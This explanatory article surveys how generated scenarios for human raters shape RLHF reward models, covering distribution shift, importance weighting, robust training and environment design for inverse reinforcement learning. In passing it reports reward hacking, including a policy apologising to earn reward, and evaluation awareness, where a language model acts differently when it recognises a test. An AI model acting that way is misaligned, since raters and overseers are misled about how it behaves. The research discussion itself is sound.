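# Choosing which situations human raters judge when a learning system generates them

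## What it means for a system to generate the situations raters judge

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that is hard to write down as a formula. People compare samples of the system's behaviour, a second model learns to predict which samples they prefer, and the system then learns to behave in ways the second model scores highly. Most chat assistants are trained partly this way. Each comparison concerns a particular situation, such as a user's question or a position in a game, and increasingly a model generates those situations. A developer who uses generated situations assumes that training on people's judgments of them will produce good behaviour in real ones.

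*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) uses the trolley problem to explain why it helps for a system to generate situations itself. A train is running down a track, and its conductor can divert it onto another. A consequentialist wants as few people harmed as possible. A deontologist, in this example, thinks it wrong to steer the train into anyone, however many people that would save. Suppose that in most cases either one track is empty or the current track has fewer people on it than the other. Both rules send the train down an empty track if there is one, and otherwise keep it on the current track, so ratings of these cases can't show which rule a rater follows. If there are five people on the current track and one on the other, the consequentialist diverts the train and the deontologist does not. That case hardly ever comes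 up, so a system that waits for it may go into use before it occurs, while a system that can generate it can ask raters about it from the start.

The point also holds outside moral philosophy. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes a "region of uncertainty", which contains the cases on which two models of the same kind still disagree although both fit every label collected so far. The five-against-one case lies inside that region and the empty-track cases lie outside it. If raters make no mistakes, a label from outside the region cannot help a learner choose between the models.

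### From scenario to policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. Dividing these steps further shows where the situations that raters judge are generated.

1. The system meets a scenario, meaning whatever situation the rater will judge: a prompt, a game state, a stretch of agent behaviour or a dilemma described in words. If a model or a search procedure produced the scenario, that is the generator.
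2. The system responds, usually more than once, so that there is something to compare.
3. A rater judges the responses. The rater may be a person, a program that works out its answer from a known reward (a simulated rater), or another language model (a model judge).
4. A reward model learns to predict those judgements.
5. The policy, which is the system's rule for choosing actions or responses, changes so as to earn more predicted reward.

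Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book), set out the usual mathematics. The standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of a rater preferring response A to response B in scenario x depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B in x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

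Equal rewards give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Fitting the reward model means finding the function r that makes the raters' choices as probable as possible, averaged over the rated comparisons. The policy then trains to maximise the average of r over a second collection of scenarios, minus a penalty for drifting too far from its starting model.

The choice of scenarios affects both averages. A scenario that makes up a tenth of the rated comparisons gets a tenth of the weight in the fit. If a scenario never appears in the comparisons, it gets no weight, and the model has to extrapolate to predict its reward. The policy may practise on different scenarios from the rated ones, and neither set need match the deployment distribution, which is how often each kind of scenario occurs in real use.

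The reward model has to extrapolate to most of what the agent does, because people have time to judge only a small part of it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors compared pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, taking three to five seconds over a typical pair. A few hours of comparisons were enough for most of the tasks. The contractors saw less than 1% of what the agent did, and the reward model scored the rest without anyone having looked at it.

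### Where scenarios come from

The most direct source of situations is logs of real use. Arena is a public website where visitors put questions to two chatbots and vote on the answers. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes Arena Human Preference 140K, a dataset of such votes from April to July 2025. The users wrote their own prompts and could choose either anonymous model, call a tie or reject both. Companies do something similar when they show an ordinary user two answers and ask which is better, though Lambert notes that some use the results only to compare models, not to train them. These judgments have the advantage of coming from the person who wanted the answer. But visitors to a comparison site may ask for different things than users of a coding tool do, for example, and any log of ordinary use will contain few rare cases like the five-against-one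 trolley.

For agents that act in a game or a simulator, the scenarios have traditionally come from the agent's own behaviour in its training environment. Christiano and colleagues cut their clips from whatever the agent was doing at the time. This works as long as raters keep getting new clips as the agent's behaviour changes. In one experiment with the game Pong, every question was drawn from the start of training, and a simulated rater supplied the 5,500 answers. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept up the same volley indefinitely. Its behaviour had changed since the clips used to train the reward model were collected. In a fixed environment, raters also never see a hazard if the agent neither starts near it nor wanders into it.

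A developer can also collect a large fixed pool of unrated material and select from it. The learner scores each candidate with an acquisition function and sends the highest scorers to the rater. One common score is the learner's uncertainty about which response the rater would prefer. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report in *ActiveUltraFeedback* that their pipeline matched or beat fixed selection methods with as little as a sixth of the annotated data. The pipeline selects which responses to annotate, not which prompts, so it reduces the number of ratings needed without changing the mix of scenarios. An advantage of selecting from a pool is that somebody really did produce each item, but the method cannot supply a case that nobody put in the pool.

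Synthesis from scratch removes that restriction. Settles traces it to *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), which considers a learner trying to identify an unknown set by questioning an instructor. In a membership query, the learner names any element and the instructor says whether it belongs to the set. In Angluin's poker example, the unknown set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second. The learner can make up two hands, such as a pair of twos and a pair of jacks, and ask whether the first beats the second, even if nobody has ever held those cards.

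Angluin had already noted that a system may struggle to generate a convincing X-ray of a possible tumour for an expert to classify. Settles recounts that when Baum and Lang tried synthesis in 1992 with people labelling handwritten characters, many of the generated images were hybrids that contained no recognisable symbol. A person has no answer to give about such an image. Synthesis did much better where no person had to answer. King and colleagues (2004) built a "robot scientist" that designed its own experiments on yeast and used the yeast's growth or failure to grow as the label. Yeast either grows or doesn't in any medium, however odd, so even unusual experiments could be labelled. The system cut the cost of materials to a third of what always running the cheapest experiment would have cost, and to a hundredth of the cost of random experiments.

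This is why later work tries to keep inventions plausible. Reddy and colleagues, for example, search for informative behaviour using a generative model of the environment to keep the result close to what could really happen. For text, language models have removed most of the old difficulty, since they produce readable prompts in any quantity. Lambert describes using them to write new training prompts from seed examples and to modify existing ones, which is somewhere between selecting from a pool and inventing from nothing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents a preference dataset, SynPref-40M, that draws on more than 40 public sources. Over 99% of its samples contain prompts "and/or" responses written by language models. Because this total includes real users' questions with machine-written answers, it is an upper limit on the share of invented scenarios, and the true share may be far lower.

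### Covariate shift, concept shift and coverage

Training and deployment can differ in two ways that call for different remedies. In covariate shift, the mix of scenarios changes but the right judgement of each scenario stays the same. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do so in cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat". In concept shift, the right judgement itself changes. For example, Americans in different regions have different names for a soft drink, so the correct label for the same drink depends on the region.

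If developers know how much more often each scenario occurs in deployment than in training, they can correct for covariate shift by weighting the training examples accordingly. Reweighting doesn't help with concept shift, because the labels are wrong for the new setting. In extreme cases, according to the textbook, there is little alternative to collecting new labels.

Reweighting also depends on coverage, the extent to which training includes the scenarios that occur in deployment. The textbook's example is a face detector that did well on every benchmark but failed on close-ups where the face filled the picture. The training set had no such pictures, so reweighting its examples could not have fixed the problem.

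Generated material can lack coverage without anyone noticing. The same chapter describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars partly on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on test images from the engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, which the detector had learned to recognise, so only images from outside the engine could have exposed the fault.

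With language models, coverage concerns responses as well as prompts. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) defines global coverage as a limit on how much more probable any response may be under the policy than in the rated data. The paper links poor coverage of this kind to reward hacking, in which a policy produces responses that the reward model scores highly but that aren't good. But the definition applies only to prompts in the prompt distribution, so a dataset could satisfy it and still omit half of what users ask.

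### When ratings carry over

For ratings of generated scenarios to hold up in deployment, three things need to be true:

1. The generated scenarios cover what deployment contains.
2. The reward model can represent the raters' judgements.
3. People judge the invented case as they would judge the real one.

A further condition applies to the system under judgement:

4. The agent behaves in the invented case as it would in the real one.

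A system that can invent any scenario may still miss the ones that matter, so someone has to find out what situations arise in deployment. In *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, Wang and Dughmi (2026) study a learner that can ask about any point, and it still needs some access to the real distribution. Without samples or prior knowledge, all the cases that matter could lie outside the points the learner chose to ask about.

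The trolley example shows what happens when the reward model cannot represent the rater's judgements. Suppose the model can only count the people harmed, and the rater is a deontologist. The model fits the ratings perfectly on the common cases but cannot fit them on the five-against-one case, where the rater prefers the outcome with more people harmed. Adding a few such cases to the data weakens the model's preference for less harm. If they dominate the data, the preference can reverse, even for ordinary cases the model previously got right. No amount of data will correct a model misspecified in this way, and the mix of scenarios determines where its errors fall. Disagreement between raters can have a similar effect. As Liu and colleagues point out, the basic preference model assumes that all raters share the same preferences, but in practice they differ in expertise, attention and values.

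Better machine learning will not settle whether people judge invented cases as they would real ones, because that is a question about people. A related open problem in the field, according to Lambert, is whether preferences that paid workers express in a professional setting transfer to the eventual users. A rater who reads about a dilemma has nothing at stake in it. If that changes the rater's answer, the result is concept shift, and collecting more answers of the same kind only increases the reward model's confidence in wrong judgments.

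Raters can only judge the behaviour they see, so it matters whether the agent acts differently when it is being rated. A Pong agent cannot tell which frames a rater will watch, but a language model may recognise that a contrived prompt is a test, an ability known as evaluation awareness, and respond differently as a result. The ratings could then accurately describe behaviour that users never encounter.

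Few studies follow a generated scenario through human judgement to deployment, so most of the evidence is about one or two conditions, with the others assumed to hold. A simulated rater that computes its answers from a fixed reward judges invented and real cases by the same standard by construction, so success with such raters is no evidence that people would too.

| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
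|---|---|---|
| Mathematical results | Coverage; whether the reward model can represent the judgements | Whether people or agents act as the assumptions require |
| Generated environments with a known reward and no raters | Coverage, for the agent's training | Everything to do with judgement and reward models |
| Experiments with simulated raters | Coverage and representation | Human judgement |
| Experiments with human raters | Whether people can judge generated cases usefully | Usually deployment, since the test is another simulation |
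| Studies of hypothetical questions | Whether people judge invented cases as they do real ones | What a reward model would learn from the answers |
| Training on generated against real prompts | The combined effect on the finished model | Which condition caused any difference |
| Measurements on deployed systems | Coverage, and whether the agent behaves as it did in tests | Often, what the raters would have said |

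## How the mix of scenarios changes what a reward model learns

Fitting a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula means minimising an average loss over the rated comparisons. If a rater chose response y⁺ over response y⁻ in scenario x, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to that choice:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

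The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen response 2 points above the other, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, rewrite this average so that the mix of scenarios and the raters' judgements appear separately. Up to constants that training cannot change, the loss is a sum over all comparisons of

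(how often raters saw the comparison) × (mismatch between the true and predicted chance of each choice)

The mismatch is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero only when the two chances are equal. If the reward model can match the true chance everywhere, it can bring every mismatch to zero at once, so how often each comparison came up doesn't matter. Otherwise, a better fit in one kind of scenario means a worse fit in another, and the balance depends on how often each kind came up. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves a version of this for responses. If no reward function reproduces the raters' preferences exactly, the best-fitting one depends on the distribution the responses come from.

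### The classical result

Statisticians know the same problem from sample surveys, where the people who answer differ from the population. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, showed which weights work best. When samples are large and the model can represent the truth, ordinary unweighted fitting is best, even though the mix is wrong. When samples are large but the model is misspecified, the best method is to multiply each example's loss by its importance weight, which is how many times more often that scenario occurs in deployment than in training. For moderate samples, the best weights lie somewhere between equal weights and full importance weights.

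Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend this to finite samples. They prove that, for a broad class of models that can represent the truth, no method using only ratings from the training mix can beat unweighted fitting by more than a constant factor. They also show that in some cases where the model cannot represent the truth, weighted fitting converges on the best answer the model can express, but unweighted fitting does not, however much data it gets.

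### A worked example

Suppose an assistant can either act on a request at once or be cautious and check with the user first. Acting at once is worth 0. Caution is worth −1 in routine cases, where it is a nuisance, and +4 in emergencies. Emergencies make up 5% of deployment, but the developer wants plenty of hard cases, so the generator makes emergencies 50% of the scenarios that raters judge.

Let the raters give these values as scores, and let the reward model minimise squared error. A model with a single weight for caution has to use the same number in every case, and the number with the smallest squared error is the average:

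- from the generated mix: 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 4 = +1.5
- from the deployment mix: 0.95 × (−1) + 0.05 × 4 = −0.75

Collecting more ratings changes neither number. The two have opposite signs, so a policy trained on the first is always cautious and a policy trained on the second never is. The trained policy switches from one behavior to the other when emergencies reach 20% of the rated scenarios.

Importance weights correct the average. With a weight of 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 for routine cases and 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 for emergencies, the model learns 0.5 × 1.9 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.1 × 4 = −0.75 from the generated ratings. A model that receives the type of case as an input doesn't need these weights, because it learns −1 for routine cases and +4 for emergencies from either mix.

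| Reward model | Ratings | Learned value of caution | Resulting policy | Reward per case in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weight | Generated mix | +1.5 | Always cautious | −0.75 |
| One weight | Generated mix, reweighted | −0.75 | Never cautious | 0 |
| One weight | Deployment mix | −0.75 | Never cautious | 0 |
| Separate weights | Either mix | −1 and +4 | Cautious in emergencies only | +0.20 |

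Reweighting avoids the 0.75 loss from constant caution, but it doesn't achieve the available gain of 0.20. It also defeats most of the generator's purpose. The developer generated emergencies so that the assistant would handle them well, but the reweighted model handles them as badly as one trained on ordinary use, and only the extra input fixes this.

For the model with separate weights, the mix affects only how many ratings it needs. Suppose there are n ratings, each with random noise of variance v. In the generated mix, each of the two values is estimated from n/2 ratings, so the average squared error in deployment is 2v/n. The deployment mix gives the same average error, but the model is more accurate on routine cases and less accurate on emergencies. A generator that produced 90% emergencies would give about 9.6v/n, so the developer would need nearly five times as many ratings for the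 same accuracy. The lowest error, about 1.4v/n, comes from a mix with 19% emergencies. Some over-representation of rare cases therefore helps even if the developer cares only about average accuracy in deployment.

### Comparisons instead of scores

Raters in RLHF usually choose between responses instead of scoring them, which changes the arithmetic, but the learned weight still has opposite signs under the two mixes. If their choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, raters pick the cautious response 27% of the time in routine cases and 98% of the time in emergencies. Over the generated mix, they pick it 63% of the time, and the one-weight model learns a weight of +0.51. Over the deployment mix, they pick it 30% of the time, and the model learns a weight of −0.83.

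However, raters can do no more than choose caution every time, so its large benefit in emergencies counts for less than it should. If emergencies made up 25% of deployment, caution would be worth +0.25 on average, but raters would choose it only 45% of the time. The one-weight model would then learn a weight of −0.21, even if its training scenarios had the same mix as deployment.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove the general version. They call anything that affects the raters' answers but is missing from the reward model's inputs "hidden context". With hidden context, least-squares fitting to scores recovers the average value of each option, as in the example. Fitting to comparisons instead ranks options by their Borda count, the average chance that an option beats the others. They illustrate this with a chatbot that advises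 students on college admissions. Most of its customers are well off and prefer other content to information about grants for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to give less of that information, which helps most users slightly and harms poorer ones a great deal.

### How common is misspecification?

People disagree about how far this applies to large neural networks. Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are expressive enough to come close to the well-specified case. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the reward model generally cannot represent the true human reward.

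A larger reward model can make better use of its input, but it can't recover information that the input leaves out. Siththaranjan and colleagues study a public dataset from Anthropic in which one group of comparisons favours the more helpful response and another favours the more harmless one. When a reward model is trained on both groups together, its input doesn't include the instruction the rater was given. Unless the prompt makes that instruction clear, a model of any size has to average over both, and the average depends on how many comparisons of each kind the developer collected. Siththaranjan and colleagues instead train the model to predict a spread of possible scores rather than a single number, which allowed them to detect the conflict in the data. Penalising responses with a wide spread also made the reward model less likely to favour responses produced by jailbreaks, which are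 prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

Hidden context also makes covariate shift harder to separate from concept shift. In the caution example, the right judgement of each scenario stays the same, so the change is covariate shift. But a reward model that cannot distinguish emergencies from routine cases can score only the caution, and the right score for caution differs between the two mixes, as it would under concept shift. Weights still correct the average if the developer knows which ratings came from emergencies.

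### A bound on the error in deployment

It is possible to limit how far a reward model's average error can grow when the mix changes, without knowing what kind of model it is. Let e be the error on a given scenario and response, meaning predicted reward minus true reward. Let p be how often that scenario and response occur in the training data, q how often they occur in deployment, and w = q/p the importance weight. Then

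average error in deployment = Σ q·e = Σ p·w·e

The second sum is an average over the training data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product of two quantities to the square root of the product of their mean squares, so

|average error in deployment| ≤ √(mean squared weight × mean squared training error)

The weights always average 1, so their mean square is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if the two mixes are the same. Going from the generated mix to deployment, the mean squared weight is 0.5 × 1.9² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 1.81. Going from ratings of real use to a world in which half the cases are emergencies, the weights are about 0.53 and 10, and their mean square is 0.95 × 0.53² + 0.05 × 10², or about 5.26. The second figure is larger because half of the generated scenarios are routine, while only one real case in twenty is an emergency. If the generator produced 99% emergencies,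 the mean squared weight for going to deployment would be about 90.

We can use the one-weight model to check how tight the bound is. Trained on the generated mix, it scores caution 2.5 too high in routine cases and 2.5 too low in emergencies. These errors cancel on average in training, but their mean square is 6.25, so the bound for deployment is √(1.81 × 6.25), or 3.36. The actual error is 2.25. If the model is trained on the deployment mix and tested on the generated mix, the actual error is also 2.25 in size, and the bound is 2.5. The model with separate weights has no training error, so its bound is zero in both directions.

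Tang, Chen and He (2026) reach the same inequality for language models in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. Their "coverage coefficient" is the square root of the mean squared weight, which would be 1.35 and 2.29 in the example. They show it is at most the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for responses. Their full result adds an error from testing the policy on a limited number of prompts and responses, and another from an approximation developers use to compute the penalty for drifting from the starting model. More responses per prompt can't make up for too few prompts, so for a fixed total number of responses, their bound favours one response to each of many prompts.

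The bound is more useful for understanding where errors come from than for certifying a real system. Tang and colleagues point out that comparisons usually don't reveal the training error it needs, because that error is measured against a true reward nobody observes. The factor for responses can also become very large. If the mean squared weight is 1.1 for each token (the unit of text a language model produces) and tokens are independent, the factor for a 100-token response is 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000. A typical training error of 0.1 would then give a bound of about 12, even though the error can't exceed 1 because rewards in their analysis run from 0 to 1.

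Held-out data from the same generator don't show how well a reward model will work in use, just as test images from the game engine didn't for the roadside detector. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) makes the same point about reward models whose prompts or response styles change. The one-weight model would do as well as any one-weight model could on fresh generated scenarios, but its policy would still lose 0.75 per case in use.

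### Shift in prompts and shift in responses

The frequencies p and q are for pairs of a prompt and a response, and either the prompts or the responses can shift. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) defines prompt shift as a change in the distribution of prompts, and response shift as a change in the responses while the prompt distribution stays the same. A scenario generator causes prompt shift, as does a training curriculum that has an agent practise on levels it would seldom meet. Training the policy causes response shift, because the policy moves away from the responses that raters saw.

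Prompt shift has nothing to do with the reward model's mistakes, but response shift follows them. If the policy maximises predicted reward minus the usual KL penalty with strength β, the best policy has a known form, which *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes as an exponential tilting of the starting model:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × exp(r(x, y) / β)

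With β = 0.5, a response that the reward model overrates by 2 points becomes about 55 times more likely relative to an equally good response that it scores correctly. The importance weights are therefore largest for responses with high predicted rewards, including those the model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained against such a model can earn reward by apologising even when nothing has gone wrong.

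Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually lower performance under a stronger "gold" reward model, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This is called reward over-optimisation, and the predicted reward can keep rising while it happens.

### Off-policy corrected reward modelling

Ackermann and colleagues treat over-optimisation as covariate shift under misspecification. The reward model that best fits responses from the starting policy is generally not the one that best fits responses from the current policy, even with unlimited data. Collecting new comparisons would solve this but is expensive, so they reweight the old ones:

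1. Collect comparisons of the starting policy's responses and train a reward model as usual.
2. Train the policy against it for 100,000 samples.
3. For each original comparison, work out how much more likely the current policy is to produce that pair of responses than the starting policy was.
4. Retrain the reward model on the same comparisons with these ratios as weights.
5. Continue training the policy, now with a penalty for drifting from its most recent version and not from the original. Repeat from step 3.

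Responses are easier to correct for than prompts in one respect. The developer can use a language model to calculate the probability of any response, and therefore the ratio in step 3, but can't calculate the probability that a user will send a given prompt. The method assumes that prompt probabilities stay the same, so they cancel out of the weights. It also assumes that a rater would make the same choice at either stage, so the probabilities of the judgements cancel too.

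A larger reward model replaced human raters, labelling 278,496 pairs of responses and scoring the results. The main task was summarising Reddit posts, and a policy's win rate was how often the simulated rater preferred its summary to a reference summary. Averaged over three runs, a one-billion-parameter language model had a win rate of 62.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 73.6% with three rounds of the corrected method. In single runs with three other models, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6%, from 47.3% to 75.4% and from 64.9% to 79.8%. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at three or four points. When GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial language model, was the judge in both training and testing, the win rate on summaries rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

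It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In single-run comparisons, ordinary training scored 59.6%. Changing only the reference point for the drift penalty, while keeping the original reward model, raised the score to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three. The weights and the retraining together therefore added between one and four points, but results varied by two or three points from run to run. Neither ablation isolated the effect of the weights by retraining the reward model without them.

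The weights were also mild. Raw importance weights vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues capped the ratio at 10 and raised it to the power 0.001. By that formula, no weight can exceed 1.003, and a pair that has become 10⁵⁰ times less likely still has a weight of 0.89. Stronger weights, using powers up to 0.03, did no better, but every setting they tried beat ordinary training.

The clearest support for the theory comes from a toy problem with a two-dimensional action and a reward model of only four hidden units, far too small to represent the true reward. This experiment used the full weights. Ordinary training stalled, while the corrected version got close to the best possible policy in three rounds. The language-model results show that the whole procedure works with a simulated rater, but they are weak evidence that reweighting would fix a reward model trained on a badly skewed set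 of prompts.

### Where weights stop helping

Importance weighting cannot correct for cases that were never rated. Suppose the example also included false alarms, which resemble emergencies but in which caution is worth −10. If the generator never produced one, its importance weight would be a positive number divided by zero, and the reward model would probably score caution as highly in every false alarm as it does in emergencies. Weighting therefore requires the generator to give every relevant case a probability above zero. Language models meet this condition for responses, but a response with a probability of one in 10³⁰ will not turn up among a few hundred thousand samples. For prompts, even the formal condition can fail, because a generator that fills in templates cannot produce anything outside them.

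A well-specified reward model can sometimes predict accurately without ratings from the full range of situations. If reward rises linearly with some feature, ratings at low values of that feature are enough to predict reward at high values. But the developer is then relying on the relationship staying linear at values nobody has checked.

Weights can also be too large to use. A common rule of thumb estimates the equivalent number of unweighted ratings by dividing the number of ratings by the mean squared weight. By that rule, 1,000 generated ratings in the caution example are equivalent to about 550 when reweighted for deployment, and 1,000 ratings of real use are equivalent to about 190 when reweighted for an even mix. The guarantee that Ackermann and colleagues prove for their method loosens in proportion to the largest weight and tightens roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons.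 If the largest weight were 10 instead of 1.9, the same guarantee would therefore require about 28 times as many comparisons. Capping or flattening the weights reduces the number of ratings needed but leaves some of the original skew.

The developer also has to estimate the weights. Each weight is the ratio of how common an input is in deployment to how common it is in training. Estimating those two frequencies separately is hard for anything as varied as text, so *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues, 2007) estimates the ratio directly. Either way, the developer needs a sample of real scenarios, though nobody has to rate them. A wrong estimate can reverse the sign of what the model learns. If emergencies were 25% of deployment and the developer assumed 5%, the reweighted one-weight model would still give caution a weight of −0.75, although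 caution is worth +0.25 on average.

Importance weighting cannot correct for concept shift. The full ratio between deployment and training multiplies how much more often the scenario occurs by how much more likely a person is to give that judgement of it. Importance weighting sets the second factor to 1. Suppose that raters find invented routine cases suspicious and score caution at +0.5, although real users would score it at −1. The model with separate inputs now learns +0.5 and +4, so its policy is always cautious. Reweighting the one-weight model gives 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 4, or about +0.68, which leads to the same policy. By real users' scores, that policy loses an average of 0.75 per case.

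### Training for the worst plausible mix

A developer who doesn't know the deployment mix can train for a range of mixes. Distributionally robust optimisation fixes a distance from the training distribution and minimises the loss under the worst distribution within that distance. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, apply this to language models with three measures of distance. With KL divergence, the method amounts to importance weighting, with weights that come from the search for the worst case rather than from deployment data.

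They prove that the squared error in the policy's parameters can shrink in proportion to 1/n, as it does for ordinary methods. The proof assumes that rewards are linear in known features and that the data cover those features. In their experiments, the robust versions outperformed both ordinary methods and earlier robust ones on mixtures of preferences absent from training.

In the caution example, the robust method protects against the chance that emergencies are common by accepting a loss when they are rare. Suppose the share of emergencies could be anything from 0 to 50%. The one-weight model with the smallest worst-case squared error sets caution at +1.5, the same value it learned from the generated mix, and its policy loses the same 0.75 per case if emergencies are 5% of cases. A narrower range does less damage, and the model switches to constant caution only once the range extends past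 20%. Choosing the range requires some knowledge of deployment, but less than choosing exact weights would.

Robust training also cannot make up for every kind of missing case. Distributions within a given KL or chi-squared distance contain only cases that already occur in training, in different proportions, so the false alarms would still be missing. The third measure, Wasserstein distance, depends on how far cases have to move to turn one distribution into another, so it allows new cases that resemble the rated ones. False alarms look like emergencies but call for the opposite response, so whether this measure protects against them depends on how the developer measures resemblance.

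## What a learner gains and risks by choosing its own questions

Reweighting and robust training use the ratings a developer already has, whereas a learner that chooses its own questions can collect the missing ones. Much of the theory on how far this helps comes from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a learner infers the reward someone is pursuing by watching them act. Like a rating, a demonstration rules out some possible rewards, and how many each rules out depends on the environment.

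### Two rewards that one layout cannot separate

In a simple example, a robot starts in the middle of the top row of a grid with three rows and five columns. There is an apple in the top right corner and a pear in the top left. The robot loses 1 point for each step, and the episode ends when it picks up either fruit. The learner knows that the robot's owner values the apple at 10, but not whether the owner values the pear at 0 or at 8. To find out, the learner watches the owner steer the robot.

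In the open grid, each fruit is two steps away, and the owner goes for the apple whatever the pear is worth, so watching this repeatedly doesn't show what the pear is worth. If a wall along the right-hand side of the starting column blocks the top two rows, the robot has to go round through the bottom row. The apple is then six steps away, and the two possible owners behave differently.

| Value of the pear | Open grid | Grid with the wall |
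|---|---|---|
| 0 | Apple (8 against −2) | Apple (4 against −2) |
| 8 | Apple (8 against 6) | Pear (6 against 4) |

Suppose the owner instead compares the two routes and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula. On the open grid, the choice now reveals a little, because an owner who values the pear at 8 picks the apple 88% of the time, while one who thinks the pear is worthless almost always picks the apple. With the wall, those chances are 12% and 99.8%. If the learner starts out thinking both values equally likely, one answer about the open grid removes an average of 0.06 bits from its 1 bit of uncertainty, while one about the walled grid removes 0.71 bits. This average reduction, called the information gain, is a common acquisition function.

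### How much a learner can identify

In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) separate what a better experiment can settle about an agent's rewards from what no experiment can. In their setting, the agent acts indefinitely and earns a reward for each state it reaches. Doubling every reward or adding 5 to all of them leaves the agent's best behaviour unchanged, so no experiment can reveal the rewards' scale or zero point. An experiment also can't rule out that the agent is indifferent between all states, since an indifferent agent might do anything. A better experiment can settle everything else, such as the value of the pear.

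They prove that a learner who can build any environment needs very few of them. If there are d states and the learner wants each reward to within ε, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the number of environments grows only as log(d/ε). The method has two stages:

1. Find the best and worst states. The learner pairs up the candidates and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. One environment can test every pair at once, so each round halves the number of candidates.
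2. Place the other states on the scale between them. In each state, the agent can stay or take a gamble that leads permanently to either the best state or the worst. If it stays, the state is worth at least as much as the gamble. The learner changes the odds and repeats, halving its uncertainty about every state each time.

For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01, this takes about 27 environments. But the proof assumes that the agent acts optimally, that the learner sees what the agent would do in every state, and that the learner can make any action lead to any state. Amin and Singh themselves call the last assumption unrealistic.

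They therefore also study a learner with a limited set of environments. It picks the environment that is sure to rule out the most remaining candidate reward functions, however the agent behaves. This greedy rule may need more environments than the best possible strategy, but only by a logarithmic factor. In simulations on a 10 × 10 grid, the learner could change the grid only by placing walls. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 mazes, the largest error on any square averaged 0.27 with the greedy rule and 0.97 with the better of two random methods. No method that used a single maze got this error below 5.

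The environments also have to differ in the right way, because in each one some changes to the reward would not alter behaviour. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that two environments identify an unrestricted reward, up to a constant, only if adding a constant is the only change that goes undetected in both. In its example, two environments are nearly alike, and a learner finds a reward that explains expert behaviour well in both but leads to poor behaviour in a third. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), some kinds of training data leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained wherever actions have different effects in deployment than in training.

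### Choosing environments for a demonstrator

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn the idea into a practical procedure for learning from a human expert. Unsupervised environment design can use thousands of generated levels because only a program has to practise in them, but an expert's time is expensive, so each environment has to count. The procedure has four steps:

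1. Draw a sample of rewards that fit the demonstrations so far.
2. For each available environment, find the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret. This is the gap between the best achievable return and the policy's return, averaged over the sampled rewards.
3. Choose the environment in which even that policy has the highest regret.
4. Watch the expert act there, update the beliefs about the reward, and repeat.

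In symbols, the learner chooses the environment T that achieves

max over T of min over π of E_R[best return in T under R − return of π in T under R]

In the fruit grid's open layout, going for the apple is best under both rewards, so the lowest regret is 0. With the wall, going for the apple loses nothing if the pear is worthless and 2 points if it is worth 8, an average of 1. Going for the pear loses 6 points if it is worthless and nothing if it is worth 8, an average of 3. The lowest regret with the wall is 1, which is higher than in the open layout, so the learner chooses the layout with the wall.

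Unlike information gain, this objective ignores uncertainty that could never affect a decision. It also avoids unsolvable mazes, where regret is close to zero because every policy does equally badly. If the maximum regret falls to zero, the average of the candidate rewards leads to optimal behaviour in every available environment, but this isn't guaranteed in other environments.

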